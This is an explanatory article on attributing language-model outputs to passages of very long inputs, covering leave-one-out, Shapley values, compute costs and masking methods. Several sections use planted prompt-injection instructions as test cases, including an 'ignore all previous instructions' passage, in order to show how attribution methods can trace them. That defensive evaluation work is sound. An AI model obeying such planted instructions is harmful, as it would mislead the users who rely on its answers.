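# Explaining language model predictions over very long inputs

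## What it means to explain a prediction over a long input

Context attribution is the task of finding out which parts of an input led a language model to a particular output. Suppose a lawyer gives a model a 300-page supply contract and asks how much notice the buyer must give to end the agreement, and the model answers "60 days". Clause 14.2 sets a notice period of 90 days, but a schedule near the end shortens it to 60 days for one product line, and a clause on price reviews also mentions 60 days. The lawyer wants to know which of these passages led to the answer. It may be that none of them did, because 60 days is a common notice period and a model trained on thousands of contracts could produce it from the question alone.

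To explain a prediction, researchers delete parts of the input and see how the output changes, read the weights with which the model combines words, follow gradients back from the output to the input, trace the internal components that carry the information, or ask the model. Most of these techniques were developed on short texts. A 2022 paper on clinical notes already wrote of "very long language models", and inputs have grown much longer since. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) mentions using explanations to debug a system that gave a wrong answer, find the malicious text after an attack, and show users where an answer came from.

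### Tokens, context windows and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word, or a single character. Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* says that for Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. At 500 words a page, the lawyer's contract is roughly 190,000 to 250,000 tokens.

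The context window is the number of tokens a model can handle at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to a million and in some cases ten million. A million is now usual for the large commercial models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for all four of the company's latest models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the small Claude Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 for some older ones. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can take up at most 922,000. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Argon. Models that anyone can download often have smaller windows. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemma 4 31B* gives up to 256,000 tokens for the Gemma 4 family.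 The contract would barely fit into a window of that size, and would fit about four times into the larger ones.

Inside the window, information moves between tokens mainly through attention. For each token, the model computes a weight for every token up to that point. The weights add up to one, and the model mixes the tokens' internal representations in these proportions. It does this in many attention heads in parallel in each layer, so a single word of the contract can affect the answer through many paths.

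A forward pass is one run of the model over an input, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. For long answers the product becomes tiny, even when every token is likely. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore often use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. For the 200-token answer it is about −21.

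When the answer already exists, a single forward pass over the input followed by the answer gives the probability of every token in the answer, so the model doesn't need to generate it again. Most explanation methods consist of many such passes over altered versions of the input, so researchers usually measure the compute they require in forward passes.

### The value function

To turn the lawyer's question into one with a numerical answer, researchers hold the output fixed and vary the input. They divide the input into n passages, which may be sentences, paragraphs or blocks of fixed length. Write N for the set of all the passages, S for any selection from them, Q for the question and O for the output that the model gave. The value function is then

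$$v(S) = p(O \mid Q, S),$$

the probability that the model gives that same output when it has the question and only the passages in S. With the full contract this is v(N). With no passages at all it is v(∅), which captures what the model can do from in-weight knowledge (what it learned in training) or by guessing. An attribution method takes the n passages and returns n numbers, the attribution scores, each meant to say how much one passage contributed to O. Wang and colleagues set the problem up in this way, and so do Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, under slightly different notation.

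The definition leaves open several choices that affect the scores, including the size of a passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences but allow anything from a word to a document. For the contract, numbered clauses would be a natural choice. The lawyer would learn little from a passage as long as a 30-page schedule or as short as the word "sixty", which means little without the sentence around it.

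Another choice is how to remove tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete them and close the gap, but note that one could insert a placeholder instead. A model may well respond differently to these two inputs. Even with the gap closed, a contract that jumps from clause 14.1 to clause 14.3 is visibly missing a clause, whereas a page cut from running prose may leave no trace.

The size of a change also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-probability. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and a fall from 0.11 to 0.01 are both 0.1. In log-probability, the first is a fall of 0.12 and the second a fall of 2.4, because the second made the output eleven times less likely. Wang and colleagues define their scores on probability, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-probability for several of theirs.

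The lawyer may also care about only a few words of a long answer. In that case, Cohen-Wang and colleagues replace the probability of the whole output with the probability of the selected words, given the passages, the question and everything the model wrote before those words. This can hide where the selected words came from. If the answer begins "Under the schedule on spare parts, which shortens the period to two months, the buyer must give", then "60 days" follows largely from the answer's earlier words. Deleting the schedule might hardly change the probability of "60 days", even though the figure came from the schedule.

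All of this requires access to the model's probabilities, which outsiders lack for some of the strongest models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests must omit the log-probability settings whenever the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. An outsider could still estimate v(S) by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back, but this is slow, and hopeless for all but short answers. Downloadable models such as Gemma 4 do not have this problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on two small downloadable models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini.

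### Keep-one, leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Given a value function v, the simplest score for passage i is v({i}), the probability of the output when that passage is the only one present. This score is keep-one, which Wang and colleagues call single text contribution. Comparing it with v(∅), the probability given only the question, shows how much the passage adds.

Leave-one-out removes a single passage i from the full input N and scores it by v(N) − v(N \ {i}), the resulting fall in the output's probability. This measures whether the output depends on the passage, whereas keep-one measures whether the passage is enough to produce the output.

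The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players, uses all the selections in between. Imagine adding the passages to an empty input one at a time, in random order, and noting how much v rises at each step. The Shapley value of a passage is its average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

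The term in brackets is the rise in v when passage i joins the passages in S. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly those passages come before i. In any one order, the rises add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the Shapley values do too. Neither keep-one nor leave-one-out has this property.

Two small cases from Wang and colleagues, with numbers made up for illustration, show how far the three scores can disagree. In one, the question is who is taller, Alice or Charlie. One passage reads "Alice is taller than Bob" and another "Bob is taller than Charlie", and the model needs both to answer that Alice is taller. Let v be 0.9 when both passages are present and 0.1 otherwise.

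Keep-one gives each passage 0.1, the same as an empty input, so by this measure neither passage contributed to the answer. Leave-one-out gives each passage 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The Shapley value averages each passage's contribution over the two orders in which the passages can be added. In either order, the first passage adds nothing and the second adds 0.8, so each passage averages 0.4. The two Shapley values add up to the whole rise of 0.8, while the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.6 because they count the same rise twice.

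Adding an irrelevant third passage, say one about Charlie's cello lessons, doesn't change these scores. The three passages can be arranged in six orders. The passage about Alice and Bob adds 0.8 in the three orders where it comes after the one about Bob and Charlie, so it still averages 0.4. The passage about cello lessons adds nothing in any order, so it scores zero.

The other case concerns the release date of the second season of the series *Andor*. One passage gives the date, April 22, 2025. Another is an attacker's instruction to ignore all previous instructions and output that same date. Either passage is enough, so let v be 0.1 with neither and 0.9 with one or both. Keep-one works well here, showing a gain of 0.8 for each. Leave-one-out gives zero for both, because the model still gives the answer when either one is removed, so someone using it to investigate the attack would miss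 it. The Shapley value is again 0.4 each, since whichever passage is added first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing.

| | Both passages needed (Alice and Charlie) | Either passage suffices (*Andor*) |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither passage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v with one passage | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| v with both passages | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keep-one, gain over neither | 0 | 0.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |

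The Shapley value is the only one of the three that identifies the relevant passages in both cases, but it gives them the same score, 0.4, in two different situations. From the scores alone, the lawyer could not tell whether the answer depends on two clauses read together or on either of two clauses with the same content. That difference matters a good deal to someone about to amend one of the clauses. Telling the two situations apart requires a measure of interaction, which is the difference between the passages' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is 0.8 in the Alice and Charlie case and −0.8 in the *Andor* case.

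Repetition also divides the score among more passages. Contracts often state a notice period in the main text, in a summary of terms and in one or two schedules. If four passages each suffice, each comes first in a quarter of the orders, and the 0.8 splits into four scores of 0.2. The leave-one-out score is still zero for all four.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader. Suppose the model's answer of 60 days came from the clause on price reviews, which it wrongly treated as a termination clause. A faithful explanation then scores the price-review clause highest. To the lawyer this looks like an error in the explanation, since price reviews have nothing to do with ending the contract. An explanation that pointed to the schedule would be much more plausible but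 false. It would also do harm by hiding the model's error, which the faithful explanation reveals.

Wang and colleagues recall a similar public case. When a user asked about cheese that would not stick to pizza, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, suggested adding glue to the sauce. The advice came from a joke in a Reddit comment that the search had put into the model's context. The joke was not good evidence for the advice, but it was the cause, so anyone trying to fix the system needed to find it.

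Cohen-Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between contributive attribution, which looks for the passages that caused a statement, and corroborative attribution, which looks for passages that support or imply it. Most systems that train or prompt a model to cite its sources aim for corroboration. If the model has misread a passage, a corroborative method may return nothing, because nothing in the input supports the statement, while a contributive method should return the misread passage. Corroboration also differs from plausibility. Whether a clause implies a 60-day notice period depends on what the clause says, and a reader can find a passage convincing even if it implies no such period.

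Both kinds of attribution are useful. A lawyer who will check the answer against the contract anyway mostly needs to find the right clause, and a corroborative citation is enough for that even if the model never used the clause. Only causal attribution, which identifies the parts of the input that led to the output, helps someone find out why a system went wrong or whether a planted instruction steered it.

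Knowledge stored in the model's weights makes the gap especially easy to overlook. If the model would have answered "60 days" without the contract, v(∅) is close to v(N), and the Shapley values add up to almost zero. (Single passages can still have sizeable scores if some raise the probability and others lower it.) The faithful account may then be that no passage mattered, which would not satisfy a user who has uploaded 300 pages. The user would be happier with a highlighted sentence containing "60 days", but would learn less from it.

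The value function v records how the output changes when passages are added or removed, but not how the model computes that output. Two models could have the same v for every selection of passages and still reach their answers by different internal steps. For example, one might look up the clause directly, while the other first identifies the product line. Scores computed from v can therefore be faithful to the model's behavior in this sense without describing its mechanism.

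### How researchers test an explanation

Researchers have no ground truth for what a large model computed, so they test attribution scores indirectly. Five kinds of test are common. All have known weaknesses, and each is defined here so that a higher figure favors the attribution method.

A tester computes the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) by removing the highest-scored parts of the input step by step and averaging how far the output's probability or log-probability has fallen below its original level after each step. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the fall in log-probability after removing the k highest-scored passages all at once.

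Sufficiency and necessity apply keep-one and leave-one-out to the whole set of passages that a method selects. Sufficiency is how much of the output's probability remains when the input contains only those passages, and necessity is how much of it is lost when those passages are removed.

To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a tester creates random ablations, which are copies of the input with some passages removed. For each ablation, the tester predicts the effect by adding up the scores of the remaining passages, then measures the output's actual probability. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, so it is 1 when the scores rank all the ablations correctly, even if they get the sizes of the effects wrong.

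The tester plants evidence by inserting text that determines the output, such as a false fact or a malicious instruction, and checks whether the explanation method finds it. Precision is the share of the method's chosen passages that were planted, and recall is the share of the planted passages that the method chose.

In tests by human judgement, people either rate how well the highlighted passages account for the output, or mark the relevant passages themselves so that the tester can compare their choices with the method's. These judgements measure plausibility, because people see the text and the output but not what the model computed in between.

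## What gets harder as the input grows

Keep-one, leave-one-out and the Shapley value are defined the same way for two sentences about Alice and Charlie as for a 300-page contract. But they take far more work to compute for the contract, and some of the scores become less informative.

### Cost

Leave-one-out needs one forward pass over the full input and another for each passage. Take an input of 100,000 tokens, about half the lawyer's contract, in 1,000 passages of 100 tokens. Each of the 1,000 shortened inputs has 99,900 tokens, so together with the full pass the model reads exactly 100 million tokens to explain one answer. More generally, an input of T tokens in passages of L tokens has T/L passages, and the total is

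$$\frac{T}{L}\,(T-L)+T=\frac{T^2}{L}.$$

An input of a million tokens therefore requires processing 10 billion tokens. Halving the passage size doubles the total for an input of any length. Keep-one processes far fewer tokens, because each pass contains only one passage and the question. For the 1,000 passages, it processes 100,000 tokens plus 1,000 copies of the question.

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) estimate computation by counting two operations per model parameter for each token. By this estimate, processing 100 million tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's downloadable model with 8 billion parameters, takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An Nvidia A100, a common data-center chip, would need almost an hour and a half at peak speed.

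This estimate leaves out attention, where the model compares each token with every earlier one. An input of 100,000 tokens has 5 billion such pairs in each attention head. With roughly 512 operations per pair and 1,024 heads, attention takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per pass, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁵ for everything else. If the contract doubles in length, the number of passes doubles. Within each pass, the attention work quadruples and the rest doubles, so the whole explanation takes between four and eight times as much computation.

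Measured times fit this pattern fairly well. Wang and colleagues ran leave-one-out with Llama-3.1-8B on a server with four A100s, using 100-word passages. It took 192 seconds per answer on one set of documents, which averaged 11,214 words, and 464 seconds on another, which averaged 18,409 words. Documents 1.6 times as long therefore took 2.4 times as long to explain. Keep-one took four to five seconds on both sets. Estimating Shapley values from 20 random orders took more than 70 minutes per answer on the longer documents.

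A long answer can also increase the computation needed. Pan, Liu and colleagues say in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that the computation required by existing token-level methods grows with the square of the number of tokens to be explained. This matters for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

### Memory

An attention matrix has one entry for each pair of tokens, so at 100,000 tokens it has 10 billion entries. Each attention head has its own matrix, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026, *Layer-wise Target Propagation*), which makes about 10 trillion entries. At two bytes each, they would take up about 20 terabytes, the combined memory of 256 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Almost half of the entries are zero because a token cannot attend to later ones, but storing only the rest would still take about 10 terabytes.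 Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Stream* that traditional ways of analyzing attention need terabytes of memory beyond 100,000 tokens.

The model can still run at this length because its software computes the attention weights in small blocks and discards each block after use. Anyone who wants to read the weights has to recompute them or save a selection. Saving one row of each matrix is easy, since the weights that a single answer token gives to the 100,000 tokens before it take up about 200 megabytes across all heads. But these rows contain only the direct connections. If information moves from the contract's schedule to the word "notice" in the question and then to the answer, tracing it requires other rows too.

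Some newer models use sparse attention, where a small component called an indexer scores the earlier text and the model attends only to the highest-scoring parts. In *StreamIndex* (2026), storing all the scores exhausts the memory of a single Nvidia H200 at 65,536 tokens. *StreamIndex* instead computes the scores in chunks and keeps only the highest, which takes 6.21 gigabytes at about a million tokens. Because the other scores are discarded, nobody can later check how close a rejected piece of text came to being selected.

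Methods that work backwards from the output need the model's internal representations of the tokens. Llama-3.1-8B produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in each of its 32 layers. At 100,000 tokens, these vectors take up 26 gigabytes, and methods that also need values computed inside the layers use more. Memory use grows only in proportion to the input's length, but Jantsch and colleagues still list memory on very long inputs among the limitations of their method, which needs just one forward and one backward pass.

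| Input length in tokens | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of 100 tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens read for keep-one, without the question | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Tokens read for leave-one-out | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Entries in one attention matrix | 100 million | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Storage for 1,024 matrices | 0.2 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 2,000 terabytes |

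### Attribution dilution

Deleting many parts of the input at once can save passes. LIME, a method from 2016, deletes random sets of parts, then fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the output's probability from which parts were present. Each part's weight in this model is its attribution score.

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LIME loses signal when it scores each word of a long document. The paper's example is a 6,000-word contract and a question about which state's or country's law governs it. The paper defines sample density as the number of ablations divided by the number of features, the units that receive a score. With 1,000 ablations, the density is 1,000/6,000, or about 0.17 per word. The paper calls the loss of signal that results from this low density "attribution dilution".

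At this density, the surrogate model has 6,000 unknown weights and only 1,000 equations. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, including many that give high scores to words with no effect on the answer. The resulting set depends on the fitting procedure and on which words happened to be missing together.

Even at low density, a procedure that favors surrogate models with few nonzero weights can find the words that matter if there are only a handful and each has a large effect of its own. But the words of a clause mostly have their effect in combination. Suppose the model needs ten particular words, and each ablation keeps each word with a probability of one half. Only one ablation in 1,024 will keep all ten on average, so a set of 1,000 would contain about one in which the model could still use the clause.

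Liu, Yu and colleagues used LIME to explain the answers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 on legal contracts and scientific papers. With 1,000 ablations, LIME had an AOPC of 0. Removing up to 100 of its highest-scored words made no measurable difference to the answer's probability. Random words might have done as well, since 100 words picked at random from 6,000 will miss a given ten-word clause about 85% of the time. They also ran 10,000 ablations on a smaller proxy model and used its scores for the larger models. The AOPC was again 0, even though this gives a density of 1.7 ablations per word for a 6,000-word contract. Having more equations than unknowns was evidently not enough, although differences between the proxy and the larger models may explain part of the failure. Scores for single words became useful only after a search had narrowed the document down to the relevant parts.

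For a fixed number of tokens, density falls with the square of the input's length, because a longer input has more words and each ablation uses more tokens. If each ablation keeps half the words, reading three million words allows 1,000 ablations of the 6,000-word contract but only 100 of a 60,000-word contract. The density drops from 0.17 to 0.0017 ablations per word.

Scoring passages instead of words avoids much of this. The shorter contract has 60 features when it is split into 100-word passages, so 1,000 ablations give a density of about 17 ablations per feature. Wang and colleagues tested CONTEXTCITE, the linear surrogate method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, on documents of about 184 passages. They used 500 ablations, a density of 2.7, and the method found planted instructions with a precision of 0.78.

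### Redundancy

A longer document is also more likely to state the same fact twice. If each page of a contract had a 1% chance of restating the notice period, the chance of at least one restatement would be about 10% in a ten-page contract and 95% in a 300-page contract. As in the *Andor* example, one extra copy can bring the leave-one-out score of every copy close to zero.

Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters by planting the same malicious instruction five times in each document. Leave-one-out had a recall of only 0.13 to 0.18, while keep-one reached 0.77 to 0.83. Some instructions ran across the boundary between two passages, so there were about six passages to find. Each method could select only five, which limited recall to a little above 0.8.

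Removing several copies together would reveal their effect, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. A thousand passages form 499,500 pairs and more than 8 trillion sets of five.

Shapley values credit each copy for the orders in which it comes first, but an estimate must sample enough random orders for every copy to come first in some of them. With five copies and five orders, each copy has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about a third, of never coming first and so scoring zero. With 20 orders, the chance is about 1%. The measured recall fits this simple model well. It was 0.55 to 0.63 with five orders and 0.77 to 0.82 with 20, but using 20 orders took about four times as long. Attention weights can also split among copies, a problem called attention dispersion.

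### Granularity

Large passages reduce computation and dilution, but they may tell the reader very little. A single passage containing the whole contract would account for everything the contract contributed to the answer without showing which parts mattered. The same problem arises when models cite their sources. *LongCite* (2024) measures the average length of the cited text as well as its accuracy, because a model could otherwise score well by citing the entire input for every statement.

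Scoring individual tokens has its own drawbacks. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) examined 200 cases in which a model had copied its answer from the text but the answer was not among the five highest-scored tokens. In short texts, the top tokens were often punctuation, words such as "the", or stock openings. In longer texts, they were often names or descriptions next to the answer. Some methods also highlighted question words such as "who" or "what".

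A highlight on the word next to the answer counts as a miss when the unit is a token, but may well be correct when the unit is a sentence. Even the lawyer's numbered clauses can be too coarse. If clause 14.2 contains a general rule and three exceptions, its score won't show which exception the model applied. Finding that out takes a second round of scoring within the clause.

### Measured effects of length

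A researcher could measure the effect of length alone by taking a question with known evidence, adding more and more irrelevant text around it, and checking at each length whether an attribution method still finds the evidence. Few studies keep the task fixed in this way. Wang and colleagues varied the length of artificial inputs from 10,000 to 40,000 words, but they compared only computing time, using one input for each length. At 40,000 words, estimating Shapley values took 18 times as long as their own search method.

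*L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) padded the same questions and source texts to 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and asked models to answer with citations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the performance of Llama-3.1-8B fell by about 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. The larger Llama-3.1-70B lost little, and GPT-4o stayed nearly stable. A separate model checked only whether the cited text supported each statement, so this was a test of corroboration.

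*MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, compares inputs in four length ranges. On nearly all of its tasks, citation quality fell faster with length than answer correctness did. The downloadable models declined sharply on tasks that required locating precise evidence, while the scores of Google's Gemini-3-Pro stayed nearly constant throughout. Stronger models may therefore keep citing well at lengths where weaker ones fail, but we can infer little from this about methods that compute scores by deleting text or reading attention weights.

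Sun and colleagues tested four such methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters. All four were less accurate on longer texts. On ConflictQA, one of the two datasets with longer texts, they often failed to place the answer among the ten highest-scored tokens. But the longer and shorter texts came from different datasets, whose questions and writing also differ, so length may not explain the whole decline.

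Long inputs made by adding padding, even carefully chosen padding, are easier to explain than many real long inputs. Tang and colleagues excluded padding that shared too many names with the question and the source text, so that the padding would not change the answer. This also removes most of the repetition that a real contract of the same length would contain, and repetition is one of the main reasons leave-one-out fails.

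## Masking many passages at once

A hospital patient's records can run to tens of thousands of tokens, but in 2022 a typical language model for clinical text could read only 512. In *Extend and Explain*, Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) trained a model that reads up to 32,768 tokens and predicts the patient's diagnoses. To explain its predictions, they built the Masked Sampling Procedure, which hides many pieces of the text in each run and estimates each piece's effect by comparing runs.

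The model is a version of Big Bird, which uses sparse attention. Each token attends to its neighbors, a few random stretches of text and a few global tokens that connect to everything. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. But a word from the patient's first visit may affect a word from the last one only through intermediate tokens and several layers, so the attention weights are hard to read as an explanation. Single tokens also carry little clinical meaning. For example, "s", "p" and "cabg" indicate a past coronary bypass operation only when they appear together. Stremmel and colleagues therefore scored blocks of 10 tokens.

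This model is a classifier that gives a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list and writes no text. Here, v is the probability of one diagnosis.

### The Masked Sampling Procedure

The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into blocks of 10 tokens.
2. Run the classifier on the full text and record the probability of each diagnosis.
3. Go through the blocks and, with probability P, overwrite each one with a special mask token. The text keeps its length.
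4. Run the classifier on the masked text and record how far each probability has fallen.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are N masked runs, each with new random choices.
6. For each block, take the average fall in the runs that masked it and subtract the average fall in the runs that left it in place.

A typical discharge summary in the tests had about 1,430 tokens, or 143 blocks. With P = 0.1, each run masks about 14 of them. In 1,000 runs, the procedure masks any given block about 100 times and leaves it in place about 900 times. Both groups of runs mask the other blocks equally often, so the effects of those blocks cancel out on average. The same runs provide scores for every block and every diagnosis.

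One high-scoring block read "consulted amiodarone was held rhythm slowly began to recover she". Masking it lowered the probability of atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, by 0.186. The block doesn't name the disorder, but doctors prescribe amiodarone mostly for it. Another block contained "nstemi", the abbreviation for a type of heart attack, and masking it lowered the probability of that diagnosis by 0.420.

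A bootstrap test estimates whether such a score could be due to chance. It draws many random samples, with replacement, from the runs that masked the block, and averages the fall in each sample. If the block matters, nearly all these averages should exceed the average fall over all runs. The p-value is the share of averages that do not. The published pseudocode reverses this inequality, which would give the most influential blocks p-values near 1 instead of the reported values below 0.001. Even if no block had an effect, about seven blocks in a summary of 143 would pass a 5% threshold for any one diagnosis, as would about 164 in a text of 32,768 tokens.

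### The clinicians' review

Stremmel and colleagues compared their procedure with Sampling and Occlusion, a 2020 method that masks one block at a time. To measure the block's effect independently of its surroundings, the method also replaces the words around it with alternatives drawn from a language model and averages over many replacements. Stremmel and colleagues object that a good language model will mostly propose words similar to the originals, so the surroundings change little.

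Each method selected the five highest-scoring blocks for each diagnosis in a set of discharge summaries. Two clinicians then separately judged whether each block was informative for making the diagnosis. They rated 400 pairs of a block and a diagnosis from each method, and 400 with randomly chosen blocks, without knowing which method had produced which pair.

| Method | Informative, first clinician | Informative, second clinician | Mean runtime per summary |
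|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Sampling Procedure, P = 0.1 | 72 of 400 | 75 of 400 | 0.89 hours |
| Masked Sampling Procedure, P = 0.5 | not reviewed | not reviewed | 0.18 hours |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 41 of 400 | 45 of 400 | 17.81 hours |
| Random blocks | 7 of 400 | 10 of 400 | |

The two clinicians agreed on 96% of the blocks. Both found about 1.7 times as many informative blocks for the Masked Sampling Procedure as for Sampling and Occlusion, but they still judged more than 80% of the Masked Sampling Procedure's blocks uninformative. The model may have relied on text that clinicians find uninformative, or the scores may have been wrong. The review can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how plausible the explanations seem to clinicians.

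The two methods also ran on different documents, 20 summaries each. A summary that names its diagnoses outright contains more informative blocks for any method to find, so some of the gap may come from the documents. The summaries were short. Half had between 1,029 and 1,929 tokens, far fewer than the 32,768 the model can read.

The abstract of Stremmel and colleagues' paper reports about 1.7 times as many informative blocks and a speedup of up to 100 times, but these results come from different settings of P. The clinicians reviewed blocks chosen with P = 0.1, which was 20 times faster than Sampling and Occlusion. The 100-fold speedup came from P = 0.5, and this review did not include blocks chosen with that setting.

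### Runtime and length

Sampling and Occlusion uses a fixed number of runs per block, 100 in this comparison, so a summary of 143 blocks takes about 14,300 runs. The Masked Sampling Procedure fixes the expected number of times it masks each block, also 100 here, and divides that by P to get the total number of runs. The total is 1,000 at P = 0.1 and 200 at P = 0.5, regardless of text length. Stremmel and colleagues therefore write that the runtime does not depend on document length.

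But each run takes longer on a longer text, according to the paper's appendix. At P = 0.1, the procedure took 0.33 minutes on a text of 500 tokens and 6.31 minutes on one of 1,000. Doubling the length can't explain a nineteenfold increase, and the software may have switched to a different way of computing attention. If the time per run grows in proportion to length beyond 1,000 tokens, as sparse attention should allow, a chart of 32,768 tokens takes about 23 times as long as a typical summary, or about 20 hours at P = 0.1 and four at P = 0.5. For Sampling and Occlusion, the number of runs also grows 23-fold, so the total is more than a year.

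The comparison omits plain leave-one-out. For a summary of 143 blocks, it needs 144 runs, fewer than the Masked Sampling Procedure needs in either setting. At the measured speed of about three seconds per run, it would finish in under eight minutes. Masking many blocks at once saves runs only when the text has more blocks than the procedure has runs. A full-length chart, with 3,277 blocks, is long enough, but most of the discharge summaries were not.

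### How much noise the other blocks add

A fixed number of runs is useful only if the scores stay accurate as the text grows. Leave-one-out has no sampling noise because it changes only one block at a time. The Masked Sampling Procedure also masks other blocks at random, and their effects on a block's score cancel only on average.

Suppose that the effects add up, so that masking block j always lowers the probability by the same amount, a_j. The random masking of block j then adds a variance of P(1 − P)a_j² to the result of each run. The score of block i is the difference between two averages, one over about NP runs that masked it and the other over about N(1 − P) runs that did not. Its variance is therefore

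$$P(1-P)\sum_{j\neq i}a_j^2\left(\frac{1}{NP}+\frac{1}{N(1-P)}\right)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\neq i}a_j^2.$$

The masking probability cancels out, leaving the sum of the other blocks' squared effects divided by the number of runs. Blocks with no effect add nothing to this sum, so padding a chart with irrelevant text doesn't make the scores less precise. But each additional influential block adds noise to the scores of all the others.

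If k blocks have the same effect a and the rest have none, the standard error of an irrelevant block's score is a√(k/N). With 10 influential blocks and 200 runs, it is 0.22a. With 40 influential blocks, it rises to 0.45a, and reducing it to 0.22a again takes 800 runs. Whether a longer text has more influential blocks depends on the question. The answer to a question about a contract's notice period may depend on one clause, however long the contract is. If the question is whether a patient has heart failure, notes from every visit over ten years may mention it.

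Length also matters in a weaker way, because with more irrelevant blocks, one is more likely to score high by luck. The highest score among 143 such blocks is typically about 2.6 standard errors above zero, rising to about 3.5 among 3,277 blocks. With 40 influential blocks and 200 runs, 3.5 standard errors is about 1.6a, well above the true effect of any block.

The formula also gives reason to doubt how Stremmel and colleagues chose P. In a pilot, one clinician reviewed 117 blocks for each value tested and found 35 informative at P = 0.1, 27 at 0.3, 26 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9, against 6 for random blocks. They suggest that masking fewer blocks isolates the effect of each one better. But they again held the expected number of maskings per block constant, so P = 0.1 had 10,000 runs and P = 0.5 only 2,000. If the blocks' effects are additive, the extra runs alone cut the variance to a fifth. The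 difference between 35 and 26 is also small enough to be chance. P = 0.5, which is faster, might have done nearly as well with the clinicians, or just as well if given the same number of runs.

### What the masking probability changes

When the effects of passages aren't additive, P changes what the score measures. In the *Andor* example, either of two passages is enough for the answer, so masking one matters only if the other is masked too, and the expected score is 0.8P. If any one of five passages were enough, the expected score would be 0.8P⁴. In the Alice and Charlie example, the model needs both passages, so masking one matters only if the other is still there, and the expected score is 0.8(1 − P).

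| Expected score of each passage | Both needed | Either of two suffices | Any of five suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| P close to 0 (leave-one-out) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| P = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.00008 |
| P = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| P close to 1 (keep-one, gain over neither) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Random masking thus covers the range between leave-one-out and keep-one, and the Shapley value is the average of the expected score over all values of P from 0 to 1. The setting the clinicians reviewed is close to leave-one-out and misses repeated information in much the same way. This is a problem for medical charts, which combine notes from many visits into one text.

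### ContextCite

A regression can avoid much of the noise from other blocks. Comparing two averages ignores which other blocks were masked in each run, but a regression uses this information to estimate all the blocks' effects together. Its estimate for block i therefore accounts for the effect of block j. CONTEXTCITE (Cohen-Wang et al.) does this for models that generate text.

CONTEXTCITE deletes each passage, usually a sentence, with a probability of one half. After N such ablations, it fits a linear surrogate model, which predicts the logit of the response's probability p,

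$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

because a sum of effects can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and a probability can't. The logit has no such limits. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. For a long response, whose probability is tiny, it is almost the same as the log-probability.

With S_r for the passages left in ablation r, the fit chooses a constant b and one weight w_i per passage to minimize

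$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\Bigl(\operatorname{logit}v(S_r)-b-\sum_{i\in S_r}w_i\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|.$$

The first term measures how badly the surrogate model predicts the ablations. The second penalizes the size of the weights, which makes most of them exactly zero. Statisticians call this kind of regression LASSO. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01. As in LIME, the weights are the attribution scores.

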